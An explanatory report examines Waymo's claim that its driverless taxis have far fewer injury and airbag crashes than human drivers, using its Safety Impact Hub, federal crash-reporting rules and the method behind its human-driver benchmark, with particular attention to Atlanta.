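# Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, and what its Atlanta data show

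## What did Waymo claim in October 2026?

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver on board. Since September 2024 it has published a running comparison between its cars' crashes and those that human drivers would probably have had over the same distance. Waymo argues from this comparison that its cars are safer. In October 2026 Doug Turnbull, a traffic reporter for an Atlanta television station, presented the argument in his column for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

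Kristofer Kusano, a senior staff researcher at Waymo, told Turnbull that the company's cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. Waymo also reported 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and fewer injury crashes with pedestrians (93%), cyclists (86%) and motorcyclists (82%). All of these figures pool data from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The column gives only one result for Atlanta alone, an injury crash rate 88% below that of human drivers, which is about one percentage point more than the reduction in Waymo's published tables. As outside support, Turnbull cited a July 2026 study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police.

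Kusano told Turnbull that the human data are the difficult part of the comparison. Waymo's cars record every collision and every mile, but people often fail to report minor crashes, and nobody logs where each person drives. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries, and Kusano's team narrowed the human data by vehicle type, road type (surface streets only, no freeways) and area. Kusano was describing a method he helped develop, and he is the lead author of two of the journal articles that set it out.

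In the published figures, a crash counts as a serious-injury crash only if a police report records an "incapacitating" injury or a death. Kusano's description in the column, crashes that send people to the hospital, was too broad. Many people who go to an emergency room after a crash go home the same day, and the 95% figure would not cover most of their crashes.

Waymo's written claim is also narrower than "safer than human drivers" might suggest. The company states that its cars have fewer crashes of a given severity per mile than the overall population of human drivers in the areas where they operate. The claim does not cover how the cars would compare with a sober, attentive driver, or how they would perform on roads they have not yet driven.

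### The company and its Atlanta service

SAE International, an engineering society that sets standards for vehicles, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At the lower levels, a person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly. SAE (2021) defines a Level 4 system as one that drives the car only under limited conditions and never requires anyone on board to take over. Waymo's cars are at Level 4. Their main limit is that each car works only inside a service area. Remote staff can supply information when a car meets an unusual situation, but the software keeps driving.

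Waymo's fleet is still small compared with the car market. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall on 30 November that covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

Waymo's public service in Atlanta began on 24 June 2025. In *Atlanta*, Uber's announcement of the service, Maredia (2025) told customers that an ordinary Uber request might now bring a driverless electric Jaguar I-PACE at no extra cost. The service covered 65 square miles, including Downtown, Buckhead and Capitol View, and riders could decline the car and wait for a human driver. The Uber app is still the only way to book a Waymo in the city, but Waymo will add bookings through its own app in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

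Waymo's cars had driven in Atlanta without a human driver for some time before the public could ride in them. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) listed driverless miles there through March 2025 with no reported crashes, but the cars had driven too few miles for any comparison.

### The Safety Impact Hub

Turnbull's numbers match the September 2026 update of the Safety Impact Hub, the web page where Waymo publishes its crash comparisons with their methods and data files. The update covers 271.3 million miles, from September 2020 through June 2026. The table compares it with the previous update, from June 2026, and the first version of the hub.

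| Area | Million miles through June 2024 | Through March 2026 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15.4 | 80.6 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 5.9 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 0.9 | 51.8 | 67.1 |
| Austin | 0.01 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | none listed | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| All areas | 22.2 | 220.6 | 271.3 |

(The 2024 figure for the Bay Area covers San Francisco only.)

Atlanta supplies 3.2% of the miles. Phoenix and the Bay Area together supply nearly two-thirds, so the 95% and 82% in the column mostly reflect driving far from Atlanta. The total also leaves out some places where Waymo carries passengers, including Houston and Dallas, which have had riders since February 2026. The five listed areas account for all 271.3 million miles.

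The Washington Times (2024) covered the opening of the hub on 5 September 2024 and described it as an attempt to win customers' trust. Waymo has since updated the hub roughly every three months. Each update is about three months behind the driving because Waymo uses crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and waits for the agency to publish them. The total was 127 million fully autonomous miles in December 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). It had passed 170 million by 19 March 2026, according to Waymo's blog post *From the road* (2026).

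Waymo published its first results for Atlanta in the following update, a year after the city's miles first appeared in the data files. It announced them on 24 June 2026 in a second post with the same title, Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Over 5.4 million miles in the city, the company reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than it would expect of human drivers. It described both differences as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers.

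Atlanta's record is also very new. Waymo's driverless mileage there grew by 60% between the June and September updates, so more than a third of the total dates from April through June 2026.

Across all areas, the headline percentages have barely changed this year. The reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% in March to 94% in June and 95% in September. The reduction in airbag crashes was 83% in March and 82% in June and September, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% each time. Waymo presents this consistency as a strength, which it partly is, but the updates are cumulative. Four-fifths of the miles in the September figures were already in the June figures, so the percentages would change slowly even if the latest quarter were unusual.

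Multiplying the published injury crash rates by the miles driven gives about 157 injury crashes through March 2026 and about 182 through June. That leaves roughly 25 injury crashes in the 51 million miles driven from April through June, or about 0.5 per million miles. The rate for the whole period up to March was 0.71 per million, so the latest quarter was, if anything, a little better than the earlier record.

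Comparisons with early versions of the hub are less reliable because Waymo has changed its methods several times. In October 2024 it revised how it identifies injuries in crash reports and began adjusting the human crash rate for the parts of a city where its cars drive most. In June 2025 it removed crashes defined only by a police report from the page. That September it said it would stop comparing crashes with any property damage, after NHTSA loosened the reporting rules for minor collisions.

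Waymo had not published a December 2026 update by the start of the month. Its page still had data through June when last checked, on 25 November. The December 2025 update came out mid-month, so figures through September 2026 may be published within days. Until then, the figures through June are the most recent for Atlanta and the other four areas.

### What "fewer crashes" means

The comparison depends on three terms. The first is driverless miles, the miles that Waymo's cars drive on public roads with no human driver in the car. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, which is misleading because many have no rider either, as when a car drives to its next passenger or to the depot to charge. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data for the third quarter of 2026, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven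 without a passenger.

Waymo accepts that part of its advantage in injury crashes arises because its cars sometimes have nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. But it notes that the count includes anyone hurt in the crash, in any vehicle or on foot, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably account for only a small part of the advantage.

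The human benchmark is Waymo's estimate of the crash rate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and public estimates of how far people drive, then makes several corrections. Waymo's own figure is a count of known events, so most of the serious disputes about the 82% and the 95% are about how to calculate the benchmark.

For injury crashes in the five areas combined, the human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's rate is 0.67, which gives the 82% reduction. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 182, and the company led its September announcement with the difference of 841.

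In that announcement Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each of the 841 avoided crashes would have hurt at least one person. That wording is too strong for a number that is partly an estimate. If the true human rate were a fifth below the benchmark, the gap would shrink to about 636 crashes. The percentage would fall much less, from 82% to 78%.

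"Crashes" here means vehicles in crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. The police record one crash in 200 miles, yet each driver has had a crash after 100. A Waymo taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done exactly as well as either of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. To avoid this, Waymo counts each vehicle in a human crash once, as it does its own. In the United States in 2022, the police-reported rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Anyone who compares Waymo's rate with one based on a national crash total from an official summary is probably comparing crashed vehicles with crashes.

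Waymo uses a rate because its fleet is growing fast. Between the June and September updates, its total number of injury crashes rose by 25, while the number per million miles fell from 0.71 to 0.67. News reports of individual robotaxi crashes will become more frequent as the company expands, even if each mile gets safer.

Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. If another driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo taxi, the crash counts the same as if the taxi had run the light. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were in crashes they didn't cause. Waymo says it leaves fault out because fault is a legal question, and this also spares the company from judging its own cases. The 82% reduction is in how often Waymo cars are in injury crashes, and no one can work out from it how many of those crashes the cars caused.

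## How are Waymo's own crashes counted?

Waymo's crash counts rely on federal reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order covers crashes involving automated driving systems, as well as driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Only the companies NHTSA names in the order, 106 as of May 2026, must report crashes under it; private car owners do not. NHTSA uses the reports to spot safety defects early, which can lead to investigations and recalls.

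### What Waymo has to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact that damages property or hurts someone, or allegedly does. A company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source, such as its own cars, a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The duty covers crashes on public roads in which the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over.

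Waymo must report the more serious crashes within five days. These are crashes in which someone dies or needs transport to a hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. The criteria cover every person and vehicle in the crash, so the five-day deadline applies even if an airbag deploys only in the other car.

The third amendment raised the reporting threshold for minor crashes. Earlier versions of the order required a report for any damage. Since June 2025, a crash that meets none of the five-day criteria needs a report only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies file these reports monthly. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers public comments on the order, that it wanted to filter out many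 incidents in which another vehicle had hit a stationary automated car. Much of what Waymo reports is very light contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Under the new threshold, Waymo must report a crash if its taxi scrapes another car, however small the damage, but if the other car scrapes the taxi, Waymo doesn't have to report damage under $1,000. No human crash data follow a rule like this, so Waymo dropped its property-damage comparison. It kept the injury and airbag comparisons because it expected all of those crashes to remain reportable.

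The text of the order does not quite require companies to report every crash with an alleged injury, although Waymo's page states that it does and NHTSA's notice describes the rule in much the same way. Suppose a driver bumps a stopped Waymo taxi and causes $600 of damage, and someone complains of a sore neck but does not go to a hospital. That crash meets none of the criteria for a report. The gap is probably small, because Waymo may report such crashes anyway, and a robotaxi's exposed sensors are expensive to repair, so even a minor crash may cause enough damage to require a report. But the gap affects rear-end collisions, which account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes.

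### How a report becomes a counted crash

Waymo sorts its crashes into four main categories using entries on the federal form. The table gives the rule for each category and its number of crashes through June 2026, which is calculated from the published rates and reductions.

| Category | What puts a Waymo crash in it | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" is minor, moderate, serious or fatality, or it is unknown but the written account includes an injury | About 182 |
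| Airbag crash | "Any Air Bags Deployed?" is yes for the Waymo or the other party, or Waymo finds from video or other data that an airbag deployed in a third vehicle | About 79 |
| Airbag in the Waymo | "Any Air Bags Deployed?" is yes for the Waymo | About 13 |
| Serious-injury crash | "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" is serious or fatality, and the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death | About 3 |

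Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash even if an injury is only alleged. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions, even if its own car did not cause that injury. In one case, a minibike rider fell off near a Waymo taxi, and the riderless minibike tumbled into the taxi's lane and hit it. The federal form listed no injuries because the impact with the taxi had not hurt the rider. Waymo still counted it as an injury crash because it would have been recorded as one in the databases of human drivers' crashes.

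The first version of Waymo's hub left out every crash whose injury severity was "unknown", including some in which a person had reported being hurt. Questions from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, led to some of the changes in the October 2024 update. Waymo then began reading the written accounts of the "unknown" cases. This change, the minibike crash and one revised report together added eight injury crashes that the old method would have missed.

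The amended federal form also splits each level of injury into "with hospitalization" and "without hospitalization", where hospitalization includes emergency treatment. Waymo counts both as injury crashes. It could use the new labels to publish a rate for crashes that send someone to a hospital, but none of its four categories is limited to those crashes.

### The serious-injury rule

American police grade crash injuries on the KABCO scale. K means killed, A means an incapacitating injury, B and C mean lesser injuries, and O means no injury.

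To identify serious-injury crashes, Waymo starts with the severity it listed in its own federal report. If that entry is "serious" or "fatality", Waymo files a public-records request for the police report. It counts the crash as a serious-injury crash if the police gave anyone an A or a K, and otherwise only as an injury crash. If Waymo cannot get the police report before publication, it marks the crash "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious-injury count.

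Waymo sensibly relies on the police code, because the human benchmark for serious injuries also comes from police codes. But while a human driver's crash counts if the police record an A or a K, a Waymo crash must also have a "serious" or "fatality" entry on a form that Waymo fills in. If Waymo enters "moderate" and the police record an A, the crash would not count under the published rule.

An Atlanta crash shows how this could happen. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13488* (2025), a federal report copied onto a robotaxi-tracking website, covers a collision late one evening in December 2025. A car pulled out from a side street and hit the right side of a Waymo taxi that was travelling at 22 mph. An ambulance took the taxi's passengers to a hospital, and the taxi needed towing. Waymo described the passengers' injuries as unknown in its written account, but entered the severity as minor,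 with hospitalization.

This was a serious-injury crash by Kusano's looser description in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, because it sent people to the hospital. It was only an injury crash under the hub's rule, and Waymo had no reason to request the police report. The passengers' injuries may well have been minor. If Waymo learned that they were worse, it would have to update the severity on the federal report by the middle of the following month.

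Waymo's summary tables do not show how many crashes are "unknown". Its downloadable crash file has a column for serious injuries, but in September 2025 Waymo listed only "true" and "false" as permitted values. If the file still works that way, "false" could mean that the police recorded a lesser injury or that the police report never arrived. An outsider could at least set an upper limit by counting the federal reports that are marked "serious" or "fatality" but not marked "true" in Waymo's file.

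The missing number matters because the count is so small. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes, one in Phoenix and two in the Bay Area, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, and each additional crash would lower it by 1.7 percentage points. Three more would bring it to about 90%, and it would take nine more to bring it below 80%. A few missing police reports could therefore change the headline figure but could not plausibly erase the difference.

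### Crashes that Waymo leaves out

The federal order covers crashes in which an automated car touched nothing but may have contributed, for instance by braking so abruptly that another driver swerved into a third car. Waymo reports these crashes to NHTSA but leaves them out of its comparison. Police databases do not list vehicles that made no contact, so including these crashes would count a type of crash for Waymo that is not counted for human drivers.

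That reasoning is sound but incomplete. Human drivers also cause crashes without touching anyone, and the benchmark leaves those out too. The exclusion would favor Waymo only if its cars caused such crashes more often than people do. The comparison can't test this because it excludes these crashes for both Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car was parked in a valid space, meaning a marked space or a spot within 18 inches of the curb. Its taxis often wait in such places with the software running. In police data, a legally parked car counts as a fixed object, like a lamppost, and not as one of the vehicles in the crash. When one federal report covered two Waymo cars, one of them validly parked, the company listed both in its crash file and marked the parked one as not in traffic.

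The parking exclusion covers only taxis in a valid parking space. If a taxi stops in a traffic lane and another car hits it, the crash counts. This matters because people often complain that robotaxis stop unexpectedly.

### How far outsiders can check

Waymo publishes more than the order requires. Its crash file lists each crash's federal report number and the categories Waymo assigned it, so anyone can look up the crash in NHTSA's public data and check whether Waymo followed its own rules. Other files contain the miles driven in each area, the comparisons with human drivers, and a map of the mileage in cells of about half a square mile.

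The report numbers are useful because the raw federal data contain many duplicates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that Turnbull cited, found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records from all companies. Companies had filed several versions of the same report, and in some cases two companies had reported the same crash. Some incidents were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car.

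NHTSA removes personal information from the public reports, and companies can request confidentiality for the software version, the written account, and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. In the Atlanta report from December 2025, all three are visible, and only the day and the street names are missing. Waymo's own crash file includes dates and locations, which an outsider could use to request the police report from the Atlanta Police Department. This is the best independent check available, and with about 182 injury crashes in total, a research group could realistically request the police report for every one. Doing so would also settle whether any A-coded injuries are missing from the serious-injury count because of how Waymo entered their severity.

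Outsiders have also been able to check the files for mistakes, though Waymo reported some itself. In January 2025 it disclosed that the previous crash file had marked eight injury crashes as having no injury. The published rates were correct, but anyone who recalculated them from the file would have got lower ones.

A crash that Waymo never reported would be harder to find. Waymo writes its own accounts of crashes, and only it can see most of the video. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add independent verification, arguing that it would delay reports the agency needs quickly. NHTSA does compare the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

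Waymo is unlikely to be concealing injury crashes on a large scale, because an injured person, another driver, the police or an insurer would usually know about each crash. It would also have to omit many crashes to change the result much. For the 82% reduction to fall to 75%, Waymo would need to have left out about 74 injury crashes, or two for every five it counted.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues, more fundamentally, that data collected to monitor companies are weak evidence for comparing one system with another. The federal reports show that crashes happened, but a company with more cars will report more of them, and one that drives on harder streets may too. Companies also differ in how much they can learn about a crash. NHTSA likewise says it did not design its data for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

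The objection applies most strongly to rankings of robotaxi companies by their number of federal crash reports. Waymo partly answers it by comparing its crash rates with benchmarks for local human drivers. Lin and colleagues accept that studies of this kind provide stronger evidence than crash reports alone. Their position paper has no crash rates of its own, so it gives no reason to think that Waymo's figures are too high or too low.

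Their remaining concern is that the organization with the best data also has an interest in the result. This applies most clearly to mileage, because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and in May 2026 NHTSA refused to add that requirement. Outsiders therefore cannot check Waymo's figure of 271.3 million miles against a federal record. A modest error would make little difference. If Waymo had overstated the distance by 10%, the true reduction in injury crashes would be about 80% instead of 82%. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator may also choose the baseline for the comparison, and Waymo did choose its own.

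## How is the human crash rate estimated?

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and state traffic estimates. They narrow both to the kind of driving Waymo's taxis do, then adjust the result for location. For injury crashes only, they also adjust for unreported crashes.

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic method for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, using crashes from 2022. All six authors worked for Waymo. They used only public data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. Waymo has since extended the method to Austin and Atlanta.

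### From police reports to a crash rate

For Phoenix, the researchers used Arizona's database of police-reported crashes to count the vehicles involved in crashes in Maricopa County, which contains the city. They divided that count by the state's estimate of how many miles people drove in the county.

To match Waymo's driving more closely, the researchers then removed heavy trucks, buses and motorcycles from both the crash count and the mileage. Arizona's mileage figures do not separate vehicle types, so they used federal estimates of the share of urban traffic made up of cars and light trucks. When a police report did not identify a vehicle's type, they counted the vehicle as 0.9 of a passenger vehicle, because 90% of the identified vehicles in Maricopa County were passenger vehicles. They also left out parked vehicles, as Waymo does when it counts its own crashes.

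The last filter removed freeways. In Maricopa County, the researchers identified surface streets by name endings such as "Ave" and "Blvd", or by a speed limit of 45 mph or less. The table shows the county's 2022 figures at each step.

| Step | Vehicles in crashes | Million miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 168,619 | 43,095 | 3.91 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 153,819 | 39,189 | 3.93 |
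| Surface streets only | 107,167 | 24,865 | 4.31 |
| Crashes with a reported injury only | 30,791 | 24,865 | 1.24 |
| With unreported injury crashes added | 44,933 | 24,865 | 1.81 |

The vehicle filter barely changes the human crash rate in Phoenix. Removing freeways raises the police-reported rate by 10% there and by 33% in San Francisco, because freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists, and so fewer crashes per mile. Removing them favors Waymo by raising the human rate, but it is fair as long as Waymo's own miles are on surface streets. Waymo says it has driven only limited miles on freeways and plans a separate comparison for them. If it added many freeway miles to its total without changing the benchmark, its cars would look safer than they are.

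As with Waymo's crashes, the severity of a human crash depends on every person and vehicle involved. If four cars collide and an airbag deploys in one, all four count toward the human airbag rate.

For the combined figure, Waymo averages the five local benchmarks, weighting each by the share of Waymo's miles driven in that area. Doing this with the published local rates gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the benchmark used to calculate the 82% reduction.

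### The Georgia records

Waymo's page does not name the records behind the Atlanta benchmark. They are probably the ones used in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, in which Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates for metropolitan Atlanta. They took both crash records and mileage reports for 2023 from the Georgia Department of Transportation, and defined the Atlanta area as Fulton, DeKalb and Clayton counties.

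Waymo may use a different year for its published comparison. The names of its 2025 data files refer to a 2022 benchmark, but those files contained no comparison for Atlanta.

Georgia's mileage reports already separate freeways from other roads in each county. To sort the crashes the same way, the researchers searched the crash records for the names of known freeways. Some roads are a freeway for only part of their length, so for crashes on those roads, they checked whether the location was within 400 meters of a mapped freeway.

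Atlanta's freeways had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, the highest rate of the five areas and nearly 3.5 times the rate in Phoenix. Across the five areas, injury crash rates on surface streets were 1.7 to 2.8 times the freeway rates.

The three counties extend well beyond the 65 square miles where Waymo's Atlanta service began, and they include much suburban driving. The county-wide human crash rate could therefore differ a lot from the rate on the streets the taxis use, so the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the location adjustment.

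### Counting vehicles or crashes

The benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash once, as Waymo's own rate does. This makes the benchmark rate much higher than if each crash were counted once, because the 5.9 million crashes that US police reported in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, an average of 1.78 per crash.

In a revised version of their 2023 paper, Scanlon and colleagues wrote that several earlier studies had compared the rate of crashed vehicles for robotaxis with the rate of crashes for human drivers. One was *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), a conference paper by Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA. The error makes human drivers look safer than they are. If it made a robotaxi fleet seem to crash twice as often as human drivers, counting crashed vehicles for both would show the fleet crashing only about 12% more often.

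They also objected that Cummings compared robotaxi crashes involving any damage or injury with human crashes that the police had recorded. The police never record most minor crashes. Scanlon and colleagues' national estimates suggest that counting vehicles rather than crashes raises the human rate by 78%, and that adding unreported crashes roughly doubles the result. A robotaxi fleet that was as safe as human drivers would therefore appear to crash almost four times as often in such a comparison. Cummings also left out fatal human crashes, which matters less because they are rare.

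Scanlon and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but their point about counting is simple arithmetic, and they are right. It does not apply to Cummings's second comparison, with human drivers for ride-hailing companies in California, which their 2025 paper lists as using the correct unit. They objected to the data in that comparison because the companies' reports to the state follow no common standard for what counts as a crash and do not record how serious each crash was.

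Researchers disagree about whether vehicles are the right unit. In a 2021 review of robotaxi crash studies, Young called vehicle-based rates improper. Scanlon and colleagues rejected this, using an example like the earlier one of two cars that collide after driving 100 miles each. The right unit depends on the question. A city planning its ambulance service would want the number of crashes, while someone choosing between a taxi and their own car needs to know how often a given car crashes.

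Waymo also rejects the number of injured people per mile, another common measure in road safety. As its fleet grows, more crashes will involve two of its cars. Each injured person would be counted once, but both cars' miles would be included, so the rate would fall even if each car crashed as often as before. The federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

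### Crashes that the police never hear about

Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA whether or not the police are involved, while the benchmark's data on human crashes come only from police reports. To correct for this, Waymo uses a 2023 study of U.S. road crash costs by Blincoe and colleagues for NHTSA. They found that about 32% of non-fatal injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police.

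If the police record only 68% of injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the full number, about 1.47 times the police count. The researchers don't adjust the count of fatal crashes because they assume that the police hear of all of them.

Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be about 697 injury crashes instead of 1,023. Waymo's cars had about 182, so the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the gap of 841 crashes in Waymo's September announcement would shrink to about 515. Nearly two in five of the crashes that Waymo says it avoided would therefore probably not have appeared in any police record.

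Some correction is clearly right, because Waymo's count includes crashes in which someone merely alleges an injury, and drivers in ordinary crashes of that kind often exchange details and leave. But the 32% is rough. Blincoe and colleagues combined a telephone survey with insurance records and other sources, and some of their data were more than a decade old. Their estimate is also national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from place to place. The reduction would be about 79% if the police missed only 20% of injury crashes in the five areas, and about 87% if they missed half.

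Estimates of how many minor crashes go unreported differ enough to more than double the overall crash rate. A 2016 study by Blanco and colleagues used cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and estimated that 84% of reportable property-damage crashes had no police report. Using that figure, Scanlon and colleagues calculated a national rate of 19.8 crashes per million miles for all severities. Using the figure from Blincoe and colleagues, they got 8.9. They had no second estimate for injury crashes, so both calculations assumed that 32% of those went unreported.

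Scanlon and colleagues recommended that researchers report injury results with and without the correction, to show a range. Waymo's main page shows only the corrected result. Its downloadable comparison file has also included an uncorrected version, but more people would see it if Waymo put it beside the 82%.

Police in California must send injury crashes to the state database, but some agencies send few or none of their property-damage crashes. In the 2022 records, property-damage crashes made up only 33% of San Francisco's crashes, compared with 72% of Maricopa County's. This makes a benchmark for all police-reported crashes too low in California, but it does not affect the injury benchmark. Waymo therefore stopped showing the comparison for all police-reported crashes on its page in June 2025.

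Waymo does not correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks for unreported crashes. It says that nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, and that the police are more likely to hear about severe crashes. But Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 27% of people with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious injuries do not appear in police reports. A San Francisco study that compared hospital and police records found larger gaps, with no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians.

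Unreported human crashes make the benchmark too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The effect is weaker for serious injuries because a Waymo crash also needs a police report to count in that category. Even if the police had missed 39% of human serious-injury crashes, the expected number would rise from 58 to about 95. With three Waymo crashes, the reduction would grow only from 95% to 97%.

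The airbag and injury comparisons both show an 82% reduction, but the airbag comparison is stronger evidence. It does not depend on the 32% estimate, and the most likely reporting error would make Waymo look worse than it is.

### Adjusting for location

Ride-hailing trips are concentrated in dense parts of a city, where crash rates are generally higher. A human rate for the whole county includes many miles on quieter streets. When Waymo launched the hub, members of the public and researchers asked how this difference affected the comparison, and Waymo introduced an adjustment for it in October 2024.

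Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed the method using more than 20 million of Waymo's driverless miles. The calculation uses small map cells of about half a square mile each. In essence, it gives the human crash rate in each cell the same weight as that cell has in Waymo's driving:

Adjusted human rate = w₁ × (c₁ ÷ m₁) + w₂ × (c₂ ÷ m₂) + … 

Here c is the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes in a cell, m is the miles people drove there, and w is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. The shares add up to 1.

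Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a city has only two districts.

| | Downtown | Suburbs | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles (millions) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Human-driven vehicles in crashes | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Human rate per million miles | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Share of robotaxi miles | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The ordinary human rate for this city is 2.8 crashes per million miles. The adjusted rate is 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 2.0, or 5.2. A robotaxi rate of 1.3 would be 54% below the ordinary rate and 75% below the adjusted one. The second comparison is fairer, because human drivers who drove mostly downtown would also crash more often than the city average.

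In Waymo's data through July 2024, the adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the airbag benchmark by 18%. It may have a smaller effect now, since the current injury benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are only 8% and 10% above the county rates for 2022. Newer crash records might account for part of those differences.

Even if the adjustment still raised the injury benchmark by 29%, removing it would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to about 77%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to about 66%. There are good reasons for both changes, but even without them, Waymo's cars would have about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers.

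The method depends on accurate local mileage figures. Government agencies estimate traffic partly from samples, and errors may be larger for a half-mile cell than for a county. If the agencies undercounted traffic on busy downtown streets, the human crash rate there would look too high, and Waymo's heavy use of those streets would magnify the error. Waymo publishes the crash counts, human miles and driverless miles for each cell, so an outside researcher could substitute other traffic figures and see how much the result changes.

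### What the benchmark does not match

In 2024 a group of academics, robotaxi developers and insurance researchers published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for studies like Waymo's. Scanlon was the lead author, and his co-authors included Teoh and Kidd, who later worked on the IIHS study. Under the checklist, researchers should match the driving conditions of automated and human-driven cars and use the same crash definitions and reporting thresholds for both. They should also analyze the data in more than one way and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

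The recommendations include counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers, and reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Waymo explains the second with an example from the checklist. In it, one robotaxi fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

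Waymo designed its method to follow the checklist and assessed its own compliance in an appendix to a 2025 paper led by Kusano. The assessment is useful as documentation, but Waymo's researchers had helped write the checklist. Independent recalculations would be more persuasive.

The clearest gap in the benchmark is that it doesn't adjust for time of day. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, and their method can adjust for time as well as place. Waymo adjusts only for place, because the traffic data give only an annual average for each cell. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, which is plausible for a taxi service, the benchmark is too low for them. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because Waymo's mileage files break the distance down by place but not by hour.

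Better data may help with some of these problems. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, studied how fatal crash rates vary by time and road type in the 50 most populous US urban areas. Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo to use in a comparison yet, and calculating similar rates for injury crashes would require hourly traffic estimates.

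The benchmark does not adjust directly for weather, traffic density or the number of pedestrians either. Comparing drivers in the same places partly corrects for this, because Waymo's cars and human drivers use the same crowded streets. It does not help if Waymo's cars use those streets at quieter times or avoid storms that people drive through.

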